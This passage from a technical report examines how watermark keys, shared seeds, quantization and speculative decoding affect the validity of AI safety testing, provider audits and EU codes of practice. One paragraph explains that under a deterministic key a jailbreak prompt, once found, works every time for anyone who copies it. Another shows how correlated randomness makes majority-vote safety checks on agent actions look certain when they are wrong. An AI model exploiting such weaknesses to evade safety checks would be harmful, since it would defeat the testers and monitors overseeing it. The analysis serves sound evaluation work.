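Responses that share all their randomness count as a single draw. If 1% of a model's responses to one prompt are harmful, 1,000 independent responses have a 99.996% chance of including at least one harmful response, but under a deterministic watermark key the chance is 1%.

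In the other 99% of cases, the tester concludes that the harmful rate is below 0.3%. This is true of the system under this key, which will never answer this prompt harmfully, but it is false of the model and no longer applies to the system once the provider changes the key.

Most watermarks leave some randomness, so their responses are only partly dependent. Let $r$ be the correlation between the verdicts on two responses, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they always agree. The average of $n$ verdicts then varies as much as the average of

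$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. This number is the *effective sample size*.

| Correlation | 10 responses | 100 responses | 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective size never exceeds $1/r$, however many responses the tester collects. In the earlier example where a response starts with "Sure" 10% of the time, repeated seeds give a correlation of 0.11 under permute-reweight and 0.045 under a one-round tournament. A thousand responses to that prompt are therefore equivalent to 9 independent responses under permute-reweight and 22 under the tournament.

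The formula describes the variance of an average, but the chance of finding a rare harm also depends on how the harm is spread over keys. With a 1% harmful rate and a correlation of 0.1, for instance, all the harm could be in about 9% of keys, each with a harmful rate of 11%. A tester who sampled 1,000 responses under one key would find the harm if that key were among the 9% and miss it otherwise.

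Voting loses its value in the same way. A provider might ask a model 11 times whether an agent's next action is safe and go with the majority. If each verdict is right 80% of the time, the majority of 11 independent verdicts is right 98.8% of the time. If the verdicts share all their randomness, they are always unanimous, so the majority is right only 80% of the time and a wrong verdict looks certain.

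Shared seeds also make failures hit many users at once. If 10,000 people send the prompt with the 1% harmful rate, about 100 of them, give or take 10, will get a harmful response under independent sampling. Under a deterministic key, either all of them will or none will. The expected number is the same, but a provider that can handle 100 scattered incidents may not be prepared for 10,000 identical ones. A failure that affects everyone is easier to notice and reproduce, though.

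Repeating a failed jailbreak prompt is pointless under a deterministic key, whereas under independent sampling a prompt with a 1% success rate works after about 100 attempts on average. But under a deterministic key, an attacker who tries 100 different prompts with that success rate will probably find one that works, and it will then work every time for anyone who copies it while the key stays the same.

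### Tests for a match between two systems

A tester has to compare the deployed system directly with the tested one if no proof connects them, or if the software might not meet the proof's assumptions.

The strictest comparison checks whether the two systems' outputs match byte for byte. This works for greedy decoding, and for sampling if both systems use the same random numbers in the same way. If $n$ distinct prompts produce no difference, the share of prompts with changed outputs is below about $3/n$. In Kadadekar's temperature-zero study, the 4,006 identical outputs from the harmful draft model covered only 953 distinct prompts, run under several settings, so the upper limit is about 0.3% rather than 0.07%.

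Outputs often differ in their bytes for harmless reasons. In the same study, switching to another 16-bit number format changed 36% to 53% of the output bytes, but no safety rate moved by more than 3 percentage points. Kadadekar therefore gives a "strong" pass to a system whose text is identical in at least 99.5% of cases, and a system below that level can still earn a "moderate" pass if its safety rates match.

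An *equivalence test* checks whether the rates match to within a margin the tester picks, such as 3 percentage points. The tester tries to reject two hypotheses, that the new rate is at least that much higher and that it is at least that much lower. With a 3-point margin, the system passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3 percentage points. An ordinary significance test can't show that the rates match, because with few prompts it will usually find no significant difference even when one exists.

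The required sample depends on the base rate and the margin. The table assumes separate random samples from the two systems and an 80% chance of passing when the true rates are equal:

| Rate in both systems | Margin | Responses from each system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 percentage points | 4,800 |
| 90% | 3 percentage points | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 percentage points | 17,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 17 million |

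Pairing the systems' outputs on the same prompts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed, provided the verdicts rarely change between systems. If only 2% change, about 190 pairs are enough for a margin of 3 points. In Kadadekar's study, 25 of 27 comparisons passed at that margin. The other two were general knowledge and reasoning tests where the observed difference was zero and the formula for the interval did not work. But one of the safety tests had only 50 questions. Even if no verdict changed on a test that small, up to 5.8% could change on a larger set of similar questions, which is more than the margin.

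Equivalence tests cover only the behaviours the tester chose to score. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole responses instead. Its test samples responses from an API (the interface software uses to send requests to a provider's model) and from a trusted copy of the model. It counts the positions where two responses to the same prompt have the same token, then checks whether responses from the same source match more often than responses from different sources.

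With 25 prompts, 10 responses to each, up to 50 tokens per response and a false-positive rate of 5%, this test had a median probability of 77.4% of detecting a range of changes, including 4-bit and 8-bit quantization and the biased watermark KGW. It was much less likely to detect the smallest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

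In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They allowed for both 32-bit and 16-bit versions, so a provider couldn't fail merely for using the usual 16 bits. One endpoint was about as far from the reference as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, would have been.

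Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect the output. One of the two used semantic caching, which returns a stored answer when a new prompt resembles an old one. Like a repeated seed, a cache makes responses to different users depend on each other, even when each stored answer was a correct sample from the model.

A mismatch doesn't show that a system has become less safe. On programming problems, the measured distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed between endpoints. A match doesn't prove that two systems are the same either, because the statistic ignores how tokens combine. On average, it equals the sum of the squared differences between token frequencies at each position. In the earlier example of two coins with one seed, both positions have the right frequencies, so the test would find no difference between that system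 and two fair coins. It would detect a deterministic watermark key if prompts were repeated, because every response to a given prompt would be the same.

No test of this size can reliably detect rare harms. If the distance between two response distributions is $\delta$, any test on $n$ independent responses has a detection probability at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ above its false-positive rate. For a distance of 0.001 and 250 responses, this is 22 percentage points. A tester who wants 80% detection at a 5% false-positive rate needs at least about 1,400 responses, and usually many more. A distance of 0.001 is enough to raise the rate of harmful responses from one in a million to one in a thousand.

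### Later audits of model APIs

Audits since then have mostly looked for providers that secretly use a cheaper model for some requests. Honest providers differ in temperature, system prompts and other settings, so an auditor has to avoid flagging those differences. *API-TAIL* (2026) does this by measuring how surprising a response is to the claimed model, relative to what that model would expect of its own text:

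$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are its expected value and variance under the model. The auditor picks the temperature that makes a batch of responses look most typical overall, then counts the responses that still score above 3. The allowed number comes from running the claimed model in 16 to 19 honest configurations and taking the most permissive threshold.

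In 13 of 16 settings, *API-TAIL* had at least a 69% chance of detecting, with 200 requests, a provider that swapped models on 10% of requests. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. Two earlier tests, including an adapted version of the one by Gao and colleagues, detected nothing in the short-response comparisons once they had to allow for the same honest configurations. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with default settings, *API-TAIL*'s detection rate was only 7%, even with a quarter of requests swapped.

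Passing this audit is weak evidence that safety test results carry over, because the audit deliberately ignores changes that can alter refusals. It adjusts for temperature, and it counts providers that use 8-bit weights as honest. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that another audit similarly failed to detect small changes in temperature, though it did detect an extreme drop to temperature zero. Ignoring such changes suits a customer who wants the model they paid for, but a safety tester has to know about them.

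Whether quantization can be detected depends on the prompt. For a small Qwen3 model and a prompt with many plausible answers, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* found that about 72 queries would reveal a provider that served a 4-bit version instead of the 16-bit one on 10% of requests. On a more predictable prompt, 4-bit responses were flagged 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% false-positive rate.

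*IMMACULATE* (2026) tests single requests using verifiable computation, a technique for checking that a provider ran the calculation it claims to have run. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, it flagged 42% to 99% of requests served by a substitute model but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those served in an 8-bit format. Even at the lowest of these rates, checking 230 requests would give a 95% chance of exposing a provider that used 8 bits for every request.

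Other audits use narrower questions. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly asks simple questions with a fixed set of answers and compares how often each answer appears. The method can also use those frequencies to estimate which substitute model a reseller uses and for what share of requests. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools an agent chooses in set situations, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions it evaluated. Tool choices bear more directly on an agent's safety than the wording of its replies does, and small changes to the prompt rarely affect them.

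An auditor can run a much stricter check if the provider shares its sampling seed. *DiFR* (2025) points out that many sampling procedures can produce statistically indistinguishable text, but fixing a shared seed makes the output almost deterministic. The auditor can then recompute the expected tokens and compare them one by one with the provider's output. For watermarked systems, this check would also require sharing the watermark key or trusting someone else to run the comparison.

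Unbiased watermarks need to be tested with many keys. If none of $K$ randomly chosen keys produces an unacceptable rate of harmful responses, the share of bad keys is below about $3/K$, so showing that fewer than 1% of keys are bad takes about 300 keys. UWBench's repeated-prompt test covers only one key. Under the loose bound that Wu and colleagues derived for this test, confirming a shift of 0.01 on a score between −1 and 1 takes about 440,000 responses.

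A provider can test only the key it intends to use instead of random keys. If it tries several keys and keeps the one with the best score, it should retest that key on new prompts, because some of its apparent advantage will be luck.

### Decoding settings in rules and laboratory reports

The model evaluation requirements in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) don't name temperature, seeds, quantization or speculative decoding. The Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

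Several broader requirements could still cover decoding settings. Evaluations must match the expected context of use, for example by using the same tools and surrounding software. They must also be reproducible and predict behaviour outside the test. The code suggests that providers show a test is sound by using large enough samples, measuring statistical power and disclosing "environmental parameters". Providers must report how they ran each evaluation and how scores compare across model versions and settings. A regulator could reasonably read these requirements as a duty to state the decoding setup, but a provider could also comply with the wording and leave it out.

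The code is clearer about changes after release. It requires providers to update their reports if a model's capabilities or propensities have changed materially, and its examples include further training, new tools and more computing power at inference. It doesn't list a new watermark or a switch to 4-bit weights. Either would count if it changed the model's behaviour enough, but the provider might have to rerun the tests to find out.

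The code may have a gap in its rules for models it treats as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Such a model must score no higher than the assessed one on relevant capability benchmarks, within a negligible margin. A quantized copy would often meet this condition while refusing fewer harmful requests, as some of the 4-bit builds described earlier did. The code also excludes models with known differences in propensities or safety measures that could foreseeably raise the risk, but this would rule out such a copy only if someone had measured its refusals.

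The European Commission announced a second code on June 10, 2026, in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code is voluntary, but it helps providers meet legal duties that took effect on August 2. The Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires signatories to add an imperceptible watermark to free-form text longer than 200 tokens.

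Signatories must test their watermarks under realistic conditions, before release and regularly afterwards. These tests measure how reliably the detector works on different kinds of text, how well the watermark survives editing and attack, and whether people can understand the detector's results. The provider commitments don't require testing whether the watermark changes the model's answers.

Safety tests therefore appear only in the first code, and watermarks only in the second. One company may also develop and test a model while another adds a watermark when it builds a product on that model. Each could follow its own code fully without anyone testing the watermarked model.

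Laboratories do report some test settings. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices in November 2025. It mentions flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and *pass@5* results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A pass@5 score counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so it depends on whether the attempts are independent. If a model solves a task with probability 0.2, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 67% of the time, but if all five attempts are identical, the success rate stays at 20%. A laboratory that ran such a test with a deterministic watermark would therefore underestimate a dangerous capability.

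### Whether to retest every configuration

One argument for retesting everything is that a proof covers an algorithm, but the running code can depart from it, as the faults in vLLM and on Anthropic's servers show. Features can also interact. In TextSeal, Sander and colleagues suggest using one of two watermark keys for the draft model's tokens and the other for replacements during speculative decoding. The acceptance rate then determines how often each key is used, so a new draft model can change how similar repeated answers are. Testing the watermark and the draft model separately wouldn't reveal this.

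The main argument against testing every configuration is the time it would take. Three number formats, three temperatures and four types of hardware, each with and without a watermark and with and without speculative decoding, make 144 configurations. Under the EU's general-purpose AI code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks. At that rate, testing the configurations one after another would take more than 11 years. With a 5% false-positive rate, about seven of them would appear to differ even if none did. Under the same code, providers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

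A retest can also be weaker evidence than a proof. If the software works, exact speculative decoding preserves an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate. Confirming that bound by retesting would take another three million responses, while a more practical test of 1,000 responses could only show that the rate is below about 0.3%.

Checking that the software meets the proof's conditions therefore makes more sense than repeating the safety tests. For speculative decoding, a tester can choose a prompt on which the draft and target models disagree and sample the first token many times at the temperature that customers use. About 190 draws give an 80% chance of detecting a fault that lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 0.6 to 0.5. Detecting faults between rounds requires the tests of whole responses described earlier. Kadadekar found that replacing the draft model with a 4-bit version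 also left all 4,006 outputs unchanged at temperature zero, which is further evidence against requiring a full safety retest for every new draft model.

Safety test results can't be assumed to carry over after quantization, relaxed verification or steering, because these methods change the probabilities and no proof connects the new refusal rate to the old one. Each build that uses one of these methods needs its own safety tests, at the settings customers will use.

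For an unbiased watermark, a smaller retest is enough. The provider can run each safety prompt once under the key in use. If the refusal rate is near 90%, 1,700 responses with the watermark and 1,700 without it are enough to check for a change of 3 percentage points. The provider should also repeat a few prompts many times to measure how strongly the responses depend on each other, and rerun both tests whenever it changes the key.
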